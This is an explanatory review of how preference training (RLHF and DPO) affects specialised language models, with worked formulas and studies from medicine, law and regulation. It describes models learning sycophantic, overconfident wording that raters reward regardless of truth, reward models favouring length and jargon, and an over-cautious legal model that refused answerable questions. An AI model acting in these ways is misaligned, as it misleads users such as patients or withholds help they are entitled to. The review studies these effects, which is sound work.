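# Side effects of training specialised language models on human preferences: rater bias, overconfidence and hallucination

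## How a specialised model learns from preferences, and what can go wrong

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. In preference training, a late stage in building one, developers collect judgements about which of two answers to the same question is better, then adjust the model to make answers like the better ones more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn its text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an assistant that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that much later work follows. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a shorter method with the same aim, appeared a year later.

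Developers have since applied both methods to specialised models, which are language models trained further for one field or task, such as clinical triage or car repair. The judgements come from raters, who may be doctors, ordinary users or other language models. Raters respond to many things besides accuracy, and a model that learns from their choices can pick up their biases, become overconfident, or invent facts either more or less often than before.

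### From raw text to two candidate answers

A patient might ask a clinic's chat service, "I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for my back pain?" Warfarin thins the blood, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. The usual advice is to avoid the combination and ask a pharmacist or doctor about another painkiller.

The language model behind the service started with pretraining, in which its developers repeatedly adjusted it to give a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next in a very large body of text. This goal favours likely text over true text, as Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) point out in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*. A pretrained model has been trained on a lot of text about warfarin, some of it wrong, and it does not yet behave like an assistant. Lambert (2025),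 in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1, a large open model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006, the pretrained version supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with fragments of web text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step. For a clinic's model, the examples would be good replies to patients. SFT makes each token of the example answer more likely, but it cannot mark an answer as bad. Preference training compares whole answers, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to imitate.

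After SFT the model can answer the patient, but its answers vary because it picks each word at random, according to the words' probabilities. Suppose it produces two replies. One is cautious: "Avoid ibuprofen while you're on warfarin, because of the bleeding risk, and ask your pharmacist what to take instead." The other is reassuring: "Sorry to hear about your back. A few days of ibuprofen with food is fine for most people." A rater reads both and picks the reassuring one.

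### From a rater's choice to a changed model

RLHF turns a pile of such choices into a score. Developers fit a reward model, a second network that takes a question and an answer and returns a number, r. An old formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, links the numbers to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If the reassuring answer scores 1.5 and the cautious one 0.5, the gap of 1 gives the reassuring answer a 73% chance. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. To train the reward model, developers adjust its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

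Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Any two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. The reward model predicted their choices 72% of the time, about as well as one contractor's choices would have predicted another's. Its score is an estimate of what these particular people would pick. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this, describing the resulting model as aligned to the preferences of "a specific group of people".

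The language model then trains to score well, under a restraint:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here x is the question, y the answer, π the model in training and π₀ the reference model, normally a copy of the model frozen after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far π has moved from π₀, as the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the answers that π gives. The setting β (beta) controls how strongly training penalises this movement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those used to fit it, and without the penalty the language model may end up giving only a handful of high-scoring answers.

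Early RLHF mostly used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step. The model answers a question and the reward model scores the answer. The program then subtracts the penalty and adjusts the model slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle repeats with another question.

There is an exact solution to the objective, and it is worth having in mind because it explains much of what follows training:

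π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / β). If the two warfarin answers were equally likely before training and β is 0.5, a reward gap of 1 makes the reassuring answer about 7.4 (e²) times as likely as the cautious one. A lower β makes that factor larger, so a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. *DxDirector*, which describes a model for clinical diagnosis, gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the usual range of β for DPO.

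Real training only approximates this solution, but two of its features carry over. First, an answer that had zero probability under the old model keeps zero probability however high its reward, so preference training shifts probability among answers the model could already produce. Second, truth affects the result only through r, to the extent that raters prefer true answers.

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round to get DPO. Solved for the reward, it reads

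r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward part is Z(x), which would require a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to one question, so it drops out of the gap between them, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs nothing except the gap. What remains is a loss that developers can compute from the language model and its frozen copy alone. With c for the chosen answer and d for the rejected one:

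loss = −log σ( β log(π(c | x) / π₀(c | x)) − β log(π(d | x) / π₀(d | x)) )

The loss depends on how much the probability of each answer has changed since training began, and it falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. At the start, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Each step then aims to make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, with a stronger effect on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. DPO is attractive to small teams because it needs no separate reward model and no new answers during training.

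Since the loss depends on a difference, it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer falls faster. Lambert counts this among DPO's known weaknesses. The lost probability moves to other answers, possibly ones that no rater ever saw, though the practical effect is still unclear. A wider gap does not guarantee better answers either. *MedLLM* (2026) reports on DPO in a medical question-answering model of 0.1 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Training sharply widened the margin in log probability between right and wrong answers, but accuracy barely changed. Where the model already ranked the right answer first, a wider margin did not change its choice, and where the right answer was far behind, an improved margin could still leave it behind. The developers concluded that at this size DPO sharpens distinctions the model can already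 draw and does not supply new knowledge.

### What changes in a specialised field

Training for a field usually has to make do with far less data than InstructGPT had. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, offer a good picture of the working conditions. They took two open general-purpose models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave each SFT and then DPO on four clinical tasks, and tried β values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Everything ran on a single graphics processor. The pairs came from quite different places:

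| Task | Training examples | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a urinary tract infection in a case description | 300 | Diagnosis by a board-certified physician | The other diagnosis |
| Triage of patients' messages | 1,300 | Triage decision by one physician | The opposite decision |
| Exam questions on diagnosis and treatment | 4,095 | Answer in the exam key | A random wrong option |
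| Summaries of discharge notes | 4,500 | Summary by GPT-4 | Summary by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a smaller and weaker model |

All the triage labels depend on the judgement of one physician, who was also an author of the study. The physician excluded ambiguous messages, which is a reasonable way to get clean labels, but the model therefore never trained on the cases doctors would be most likely to disagree on.

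Price explains a good part of the shortage. Lambert estimates that a single human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. For *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid physicians for their judgements. They started with 103,575 questions put to general chatbots, each with a pair of competing answers, and kept the 7,034 about health. Three physicians judged each pair again, and physicians also revised a checklist of what a good answer to each question should contain. The work involved 111 physicians and took 632 hours in total. At $24 an hour, it cost about $15,000, or a little over two dollars per pair.

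The original pairs also carried labels from general users, so the physicians' choices can be compared with those of lay people. Each physician agreed with the user's label on only 60 to 64% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. All three physicians agreed with each other on 55% of pairs, which works out to about 70% agreement between any two of them. So doctors and lay users do want different things from a medical answer, but a doctor disagrees with a user not much more often than with another doctor.

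Many teams avoid the expense of collecting human preferences. *Reinforcement learning for LLM-based explainable TCM prescription recommendation with implicit preferences* describes a system that recommends prescriptions in traditional Chinese medicine. Its developers took preferences from a smaller language model because manual annotation would have cost too much. *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation* (2025) describes a car-diagnosis model whose developers used UltraFeedback, a general-purpose collection of preference pairs. They left building an automotive set for later and did not ask mechanics which of two answers was better. A model with specialised knowledge can therefore have unspecialised preferences.

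### Preference judgements and correctness labels

A correctness label comes from a checked answer or source, such as an exam key that gives the right diagnosis. A preference judgement records which of two replies a rater liked better. DPO takes both in the same form, as a pair with one answer marked chosen and the other rejected, and the algorithm does not distinguish between them. If the label on the warfarin pair had come from a reference work on drug interactions, the cautious answer would have been marked chosen, whatever its tone.

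Both answers in a preference judgement may be false. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, for example clearer or less wrong. In mathematics and similar fields, developers can build pairs in which only the chosen answer is correct. Where a program can check the result, they can reward correct answers directly instead of using pairs, a method known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

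Some preference labels are meant to teach tone. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) rewrote doctors' replies in a more soothing style, then ran DPO with the soothing version as the chosen answer and the doctor's original as the rejected one. The model learns a gentler bedside manner if the rewrites keep the medical content, but if a rewrite dropped a warning, training would favour leaving it out.

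A physician's choice is harder to interpret, since it may reflect a fact about drug safety or a liking for short paragraphs. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that a rater can play. Raters may extend the designers' own standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may give evidence about a fact, in which case their expertise matters. Or they may have authority as representatives of the public who are entitled to a say. Only evidence about facts can serve as a correctness label, and simply asking raters which answer they prefer need not yield evidence of anything. Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate questions and choosing the raters and wording to suit each one. For the warfarin pair, that would mean asking a pharmacist whether the advice is safe and asking patients whether the tone is kind.

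A model can be trained on one set of priorities and evaluated on another. In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

Physicians can prefer a specialised model even when it matches recorded treatment decisions slightly less often. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, trained models on more than 8,000 fertility treatment records from a Chinese hospital. One model had only SFT. Another also had reinforcement learning, which raised its average agreement with the recorded decisions to 77.1%, against 76.7% for the SFT model. Physicians then compared answers to 100 cases without knowing their source. They chose the SFT model's answer as the best in 51.2% of comparisons, the reinforcement-learning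 model's in 26.2%, and the plan written by the patient's own doctors in 22.7%. They found the SFT model's reasoning clearer and its plans more feasible, but they also marked more of its answers as containing invented material, 18.6% against 15.0%.

The accuracy gap is under half a percentage point, so this is weak evidence that doctors dislike accurate answers. It is better evidence that a panel's preferences and an accuracy score can rank the same two models in opposite order. The result also casts some doubt on the correctness labels, because the study counted whatever the hospital's doctors had decided at the time as the "right" answer, and the panel liked that answer least.

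### Hallucination and calibration

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source the model was given. Researchers tend to measure one half of this definition or the other. Ouyang and colleagues counted information in the output that was not in the input, in tasks such as summarising, while Srivastava and Aggarwal use the word for plausible text that is factually wrong. A summary can be faithful to its source and still be false if the source is mistaken. The review *Decoding large language models for radiology* describes how a model that writes reports on scans may refer to earlier examinations that it has made up.

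Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them are right. Researchers measure confidence either from the probabilities the model computes or from what it writes ("I am 95% sure", "certainly"), which they call verbalised confidence. The two can differ, and patients normally see only verbalised confidence.

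The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions. It gives 60 of the answers at 95% confidence, and 45 of those are right, which is 75%. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence, and 24 of those are right, which is exactly 60%. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so

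ECE = 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12

All of this error is overconfidence, but ECE does not measure the direction of the error. A model that gave the 60 answers at 75% confidence and got 95% of them right would be underconfident and have the same ECE.

A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence levels do not help users tell right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example gets 69 answers right out of 100. If it gave every answer 69% confidence, its ECE would be 0, but a doctor would still not know which answers to check. A second measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Giving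 every answer 69% confidence scores 0.5. The original model, with its two levels of confidence, scores about 0.58, which is not much better. Relabelling its 95% answers as 75% would eliminate the calibration error but not change the AUROC, because the answers would stay in the same order. A study that reports only one of these measures can therefore miss a problem that the other would reveal.

Preference training can harm the patient on warfarin in several ways. The model may take on its raters' biases, so that raters who like reassurance produce a reassuring model. It may become overconfident if raters prefer firm answers to hedged ones and do not check which are right. And it may invent facts more or less often than before, depending on whether the raters noticed the invented ones.

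Researchers disagree about what causes these problems. Some see little wrong with the method and argue that it makes specialised models more accurate when the labels are good. Others argue that it teaches a model to say what raters like, whether or not it is true. The cause may also lie outside the method, in pretraining and in the tests developers use to score their models, which often give credit for a lucky guess but none for admitting doubt.

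## The view that preference training makes specialised models more accurate

Teams that apply preference training in medicine and law mostly do so to reduce mistakes, and several report that it works. They argue that a model learns more from a correct answer paired with a wrong one than from a correct answer alone. If so, bias, overconfidence and hallucination come from bad labels, and preference training with good labels makes a model more accurate.

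### What a wrong answer adds

SFT makes every word of the example answer more likely, whether or not the word matters. Suppose a clinic's model can give two answers that differ only in the last word: "With warfarin, ibuprofen is unsafe" and "With warfarin, ibuprofen is safe". Before training, it produces the shared opening 10% of the time and then picks each ending half the time, so each full answer has a probability of 5%. SFT on the correct answer might raise the probability of the opening to 40% and that of the ending "unsafe" to 70%. The correct answer then rises to 28%, but the wrong answer also rises, to 12%. About 80% of the fall in the training loss comes from the shared opening.

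DPO handles the same pair differently because its loss depends on how the log probabilities of the two answers have changed relative to each other. An answer's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, so the shared opening adds the same amount to both answers and cancels. Training therefore acts only on the choice between "safe" and "unsafe".

Savage and colleagues, who ran the clinical experiments with DPO on a single graphics processor, make a looser version of this argument. They suggest that SFT strengthens simple "word-association" reasoning, while the contrast with a wrong answer lets the model recognise more complex patterns. Liu and colleagues tried DPO in their fertility study for another reason. Because it applies to every token of an answer, they expected the model to learn the experts' reasoning as well as the final treatment plan. This expectation fits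 poorly with the warfarin example, where DPO helps because it ignores most of the answer.

### Gains on clinical tasks

Savage and colleagues trained two general-purpose models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with SFT until each model's error on held-out examples levelled off. They picked the best version of each and trained it further with DPO on the same training data. They then compared the original, SFT and DPO versions on new test examples. For the exam questions, they removed the multiple-choice options so that the model had to produce a diagnosis or treatment itself, and at least two physicians graded each answer.

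They scored triage and the infection task with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive calls that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

| Task | Llama 3: original | SFT | SFT + DPO | Mistral: original | SFT | SFT + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended exam questions (accuracy) | 7% | 28% | 36% | 22% | 33% | 40% |
| Triage: doctor or medical assistant (F1) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
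| Triage: urgent or not (F1) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Summaries (grade from 1 to 5) | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |
| Spotting a urinary tract infection (F1) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The 0.52 for Mistral comes from the article's abstract; the main text has 0.58. DPO improves on either figure.

On the 410 exam questions, Llama 3 got about 33 more answers right with DPO, and Mistral about 29 more. Both gains are unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.003 and 0.004, against a threshold of 0.01, adjusted for testing five outcomes). Both models still got most of the questions wrong. DPO took two to four times as much computing time as SFT.

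Savage and colleagues conclude that SFT is enough for simple tasks with clear rules, such as the infection task, and that DPO is worth the extra resources for harder ones. The scores support this advice only weakly. SFT had already brought the infection task to 0.97 or 0.98, so DPO had almost no room to improve it, whether or not the task was simple. Triage by urgency, which they class as complex, improved with DPO in only one of the two models. The explanation about word association and deeper patterns is a guess that they did not test.

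Size may also matter, since DPO barely changed accuracy in the much smaller model of *MedLLM*.

### What the labels in these experiments can show

The exam result is the most convincing of the five because the labels came from an answer key. The physicians who graded the test answers agreed with each other on 97.2% of them, so personal taste had little effect on the scoring. But nobody in this part of the study said which answer they preferred. The result shows that a model can learn from contrasts between right and wrong answers, which differs from learning what raters like.

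The physician who labelled the triage messages for training, using a written list of criteria, also labelled the test messages. The rise in Llama 3's score from 0.58 to 0.74 therefore measures closer agreement with that doctor. If the doctor tended to send too many messages to physicians and too few to medical assistants, a model that copied this tendency would score better than one that corrected it. The study can't show whether patients would be better off, or whether another doctor would have accepted the same decisions, and doctors often disagree on such judgements. The test set, like the training set, contained no ambiguous messages, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model handles hard cases. The result is still useful for a clinic that trusts its triage doctor and wants a model that makes similar decisions.

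For the summaries, GPT-4 both wrote the preferred examples and graded the results. DPO trained the models to write more like GPT-4 and less like Llama 2, which wrote the rejected examples, so GPT-4 was grading writing that resembled its own. SFT has the same problem because it also imitates GPT-4, but DPO pushes further in that direction. DPO scored only 0.10 to 0.13 points higher than SFT on a five-point scale. Some of that gain may come from better content, but the study's design can't separate content from style, and no clinician checked whether the summaries were true to the notes.

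### Is it the contrast, or just more training?

A DPO model has had more training than the SFT model it started from, and the extra training might explain why it performs better. Savage and colleagues partly guarded against this by running SFT until the error stopped falling, but they did not give an SFT model as much extra computing time as DPO used.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a closer comparison in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models*. They took two specialised models that answer questions about medical images, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, and sampled 10,000 instructions from each model's training data. They gave one copy of each model more SFT on these samples, and trained each of the other copies with one of nine forms of DPO, using preference pairs built from the same samples. The chosen answer was usually the reference answer,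 and the rejected side had a deliberately corrupted answer or image.

Every form of DPO improved accuracy on image questions, but so did SFT. LLaVA-Med's accuracy rose from 38.7% to 41.0% with SFT and to between 39.0% and 42.0% with DPO. HuatuoGPT-Vision's rose from 49.1% to 51.9% with SFT and to between 49.6% and 53.2% with DPO. Kim and colleagues concluded that much of DPO's apparent benefit may come from additional training. On longer outputs, such as chest X-ray reports, no form of DPO was reliably better.

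DPO did better in their expert review. Two experts examined 40 image captions from each of four versions of LLaVA-Med. They found severe misreadings of the image in 82.5% of the original model's captions and 85% of the SFT model's, but only 50% after DPO with planted errors. Minor misreadings rose from 7.5% to 30% over the same change, so many serious errors had become smaller ones. Forty captions is a small sample, but the fall from 85% to 50% is large, and the accuracy scores on image questions did not reflect it.

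Kim and colleagues then built pairs around the mistakes they had seen most often, such as confusing left and right or naming the wrong part of the body. They used GPT-4o to create each wrong answer by changing only the relevant term in the correct one, keeping the length and tone the same. With these pairs, LLaVA-Med reached about 45.5%, well above both SFT and the best of the nine earlier forms. The selection of images also changed, so some of the gain may come from better training images. Still, the result suggests that DPO's effectiveness depends heavily on how the right and wrong answers differ.

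*Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Two medical reports on similar scans differ in their findings and also in many choices of wording that have no clinical meaning, and DPO on an ordinary pair of reports trains on both differences at once.

### Pairs that target factual errors

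Three teams in 2026 built their pairs specifically to reduce invented or mistaken statements. None of them asked people which answer they liked better.

#### Clinical summaries

In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, to turn notes on a hospital stay into a summary for the patient. The model first wrote a summary. A program called MedCAT compared the medical concepts in the summary with those in the notes and marked any that the notes did not support, and the model then revised the marked passages. This cycle repeated until MedCAT found nothing more to mark or the cycle reached a fixed limit. For preference training, the revised summary was the chosen answer and the first draft was the rejected one.

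Clinicians who did not know which model had written each summary then counted statements that were unsupported by the notes, contradicted them, or were medically wrong. They found 29 in the original model's summaries, 57 after SFT on clinician-written summaries, and 15 after DPO. They also rated the DPO summaries higher than the original model's for consistency, coherence and relevance, and the same for fluency.

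A likely explanation for the doubling after SFT is that the clinicians the model imitated knew more about their patients than the notes contain. A model that imitates them learns to add details that aren't in the notes, and invents them when it has no source. The number of unsupported procedures, for instance, rose from 2 to 11 after SFT and fell to 1 after DPO.

Nearly all the improvement came from a drop in unsupported statements, from 21 to 7. Statements that contradicted the notes stayed at 8. When the original model revised its drafts with MedCAT's help, without further training, only one contradiction remained. The revisions could evidently fix contradictions, but DPO did not teach the model to avoid them in a first draft.

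The comparison with SFT also changes both the training method and the data, since SFT used the clinicians' summaries and DPO used corrected versions of the model's own. SFT on the corrected summaries would have shown how much the rejected drafts added. In smaller models, the count fell from 26 to 13 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only from 15 to 13 for Google's Gemma 3 4B. A single clinician did the counting in both cases.

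#### Legal questions

Lawyers often use language models with a search system that finds passages in a collection of documents and gives them to the model. If the search returns the wrong passage, the model should decline to answer. Maniyar, Singh and Reddy (2026), in *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization*, used 1,918 questions about Australian law to train Llama 3.2 1B, a small general-purpose model, to decline in such cases.

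Each question produced two preference pairs. In one, the model received the correct passage, and the reference answer was preferred to a refusal. In the other, it received a passage from an unrelated document, and the refusal was preferred, even though the reference answer was still true. This teaches the model to be faithful to the passage it is given rather than truthful in general.

Before training, an instruction to refuse when the passage was insufficient made the model far too cautious. It refused 53.2% of the time with the correct passage and 87.3% with the wrong one. When Maniyar and colleagues removed the instruction, the model answered almost every question that came with the correct passage but no longer refused reliably when the passage was wrong. After DPO, refusals fell to 1.5% with the correct passage and rose to 99.3% with the wrong one. The answers also became closer in meaning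 to the reference answers, as the average similarity score rose from 0.853 to 0.907.

These are large changes on 150 test questions, but refusal is only an indirect measure of hallucination. A model can answer from the correct passage and still get the law wrong, and Maniyar and colleagues did not count such errors. The wrong passages were also easy to recognise because they came from random documents. The team points out that legal search tends to fail in practice because documents resemble one another, so the wrong passage often looks right. The study also lacked a comparison with SFT, which might have produced much of the same change by training the model to imitate the same answers and refusals.

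#### Details in regulations

The strongest evidence that the form of the preference pair matters comes from Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*. They studied errors that change what a statement requires but still look plausible. In one example, a hydrogen storage site operates at 75 megapascals, but the standard allows no more than 70. The untrained model copied the 75 from the question and gave it as the limit.

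DetailDPO makes each rejected answer by changing exactly one detail in a correct analysis of a set of regulations. The detail may be a numerical limit, a unit, the range of cases covered, the strength of an obligation ("shall" to "should") or a condition. For numerical limits, a program raises or lowers the figure by 10 to 20%. Training used 10,000 pairs of correct and altered analyses, drawn from real Chinese, American and European regulations and from artificial documents. The main measure was the detail error rate, the share of these details that a model gets wrong when judged against expert annotations.

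The error rate of Qwen2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, was 28% without training, 19% after SFT, 16% after RLHF, 15% after DPO with randomly generated wrong answers, and 11% after DetailDPO. The two DPO versions differ mainly in their rejected answers, so the drop from 15% to 11% is good evidence that planting a single error in those answers helps. DetailDPO also trained the model to quote its sources, but without that training the error rate was still only 12%.

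Liu, Chong and colleagues also measured where training acted by comparing the gradient at the changed details with the gradient elsewhere. The gradient determines how strongly each token changes the model's parameters. With DetailDPO, it was 3.8 times as large at the details as elsewhere, but with the random wrong answers it was only 1.1 times as large. This is the cancellation from the warfarin example, observed in a real model. The gradients from words after a changed detail do not cancel exactly, because those words follow different text, but their effect was small.

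The gain held in larger models, with the error rate of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 falling from 14% to 6%. It also carried over to fields outside the training data. The 7-billion-parameter model's error rate fell from 26% to 15% on financial filings and from 24% to 14% on clinical guidelines, and both final rates were lower than with SFT or ordinary DPO. These results make it less likely that the model had only learned the quirks of the training documents, which is a real concern because 150 of the 322 source documents were artificial and the team had rebuilt some of the Chinese standards from partial public information. The method requires someone to know in advance which kinds of detail go wrong and to have a correct answer to corrupt.

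### Separating safety from style

Most questions from patients have no single correct answer in which to plant an error. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, tried to keep the labels strict in such cases by scoring answers against a checklist. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a checklist for each of about 50,000 medical questions, with physicians correcting samples along the way, and GPT-4.1 judged answers against it. GPT-4.1's judgements matched those of human experts 93.2% of the time. The team used these labels to train a reward model that scores each criterion separately, then combined the scores:

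reward = clip(S₁ + αS₂, 0, 1 + m) − λS₃

S₁ is the weighted share of essential points the answer covers, at most 1. S₂ counts extras such as empathy, at a reduced weight α, and S₃ counts safety violations. The clip keeps the first part between 0 and 1 + m, where m is a small allowance for the extras. Since λ is at least 1 + m, a single violation reduces the reward to zero or below, however complete or kind the answer is.

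In the abstract, Geng and colleagues report that this approach improved Qwen3 8B, a general-purpose model, by 22.3% in overall accuracy and 21.7% in safety. Those figures match a comparison of how often the reward model and the original Qwen3 8B picked the better of two answers written by other models. They do not measure how well the trained model answers patients' questions.

The new reward also led to better answers, though the differences were smaller. On HealthBench, which scores medical conversations against criteria written by physicians, Qwen3 8B scored 53.6 after training with the new reward, compared with 46.3 to 47.4 with three other medical reward schemes. This comparison and a similar one on the team's own test show that a detailed reward beats cruder ones, but neither includes the model before preference training, so they don't show how much that training adds. A separate experiment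 on Chinese clinical tasks did include an SFT model, and the model trained with the new reward beat it in all seven categories, by 5% to 29%.

Geng and colleagues also trained a version that combined safety and quality into one score. It reached 73.2 overall on their test, compared with 76.4 when the criteria were kept separate. They report a wider gap on safety alone, 81.5 compared with 90.3, but the trained model's scores on the separate criteria match those listed elsewhere for the reward model to two decimal places. That looks like a copying error, so the overall score is more reliable. When they weakened the safety penalty so that other qualities could outweigh it, the model began to write very long answers, which scored well enough on other criteria to make up for unsafe advice.

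## The view that preference training teaches what raters like

The most convincing gains in medicine and regulation came from pairs in which someone had already established which answer was right. Critics of preference training focus on the more common case, in which raters can't check the answers they choose between. Raters can still judge whether an answer sounds confident, looks well organised and agrees with what the user already thinks. Training then rewards these qualities and makes them more common, whether or not the answers are true. A slight preference for these qualities is enough to cause this, even among careful raters.

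### How a small preference grows

Suppose the clinic's model can word the same advice about ibuprofen in two ways, one confident and one hedged. Raters who can't tell whether the advice is right choose the confident wording 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in reward between the two wordings is

log(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

The exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of the confident wording by exp(0.20 / β), which is about 7.4 when β is 0.1. If the model used each wording equally often before training, it now uses the confident wording about 88% of the time, although raters still prefer that wording 55% of the time.

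| Raters choose the confident wording | Trained model uses it, β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 69% | 57% | 54% |
| 55% | 88% | 66% | 60% |
| 60% | 98% | 79% | 69% |

These figures assume that the model has only two possible answers, that the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. They also depend on how often the model used the confident wording before training. With β at 0.1, a model that started at 10% would end at 45%.

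Real training may stop well short of this. Developers run a limited number of steps, and the same parameters handle every question, so the model can't adjust its wording freely for each one. The model can also give a vast number of answers, which differ in many ways besides confidence.

Raters may also reward accuracy, and by the same arithmetic training then favours right answers. Suppose raters notice enough errors to choose a right answer over an equally confident wrong one 60% of the time, which is a reward gap of 0.41. If the two rewards add up, a hedged right answer beats a confident wrong one by about 0.20, and training increases the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one nearly eightfold. Training still makes confident wording more common in both right and wrong answers. The critics' case therefore depends on how much raters reward manner compared with accuracy,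 which is a question for experiments.

### What raters miss in confident text

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo ran an early test in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They had general-purpose models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked factual errors and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of the texts themselves.

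| Style of text | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative texts had the most errors of the three groups, but the crowdworkers marked the fewest in them. The researchers' percentages come from only about 60 texts per style, and they concede that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. Still, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide for these limitations to explain. The cautious texts may have had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

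Other crowdworkers rated overall quality by their own criteria. They gave higher scores to texts that sounded more assertive (a correlation of 0.68), though good texts may also come across as more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that refusing to answer lowered the quality score more than any other kind of error, and much more than factual errors did. A model trained on such scores would be penalised more for declining a question than for answering it wrongly.

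The study examined ratings but did not train a model on them. It found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model of similar rated quality, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence that RLHF caused the difference. None of the texts was medical advice. A patient reading about warfarin is probably less able to spot an error than a crowdworker checking a how-to guide with a search engine, but this is an inference from the study's figures, which do not measure it.

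### Which features earn a high score

Longer answers often contain more facts, and jargon often comes from people who know the subject, so to find out what a reward model responds to, researchers have to change one feature and leave the rest alone. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add one of these features, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both.

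For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four open reward models scored the same pairs. People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, while the reward models scored it higher 60.1% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. Both tended to prefer lists. Across all five features, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on about 39% of pairs.

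Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the cause in Skywork, a collection of preference pairs used to train these reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The jargon figure is very close to the 55% in the worked example, and with β at 0.1 it would grow to 85%.

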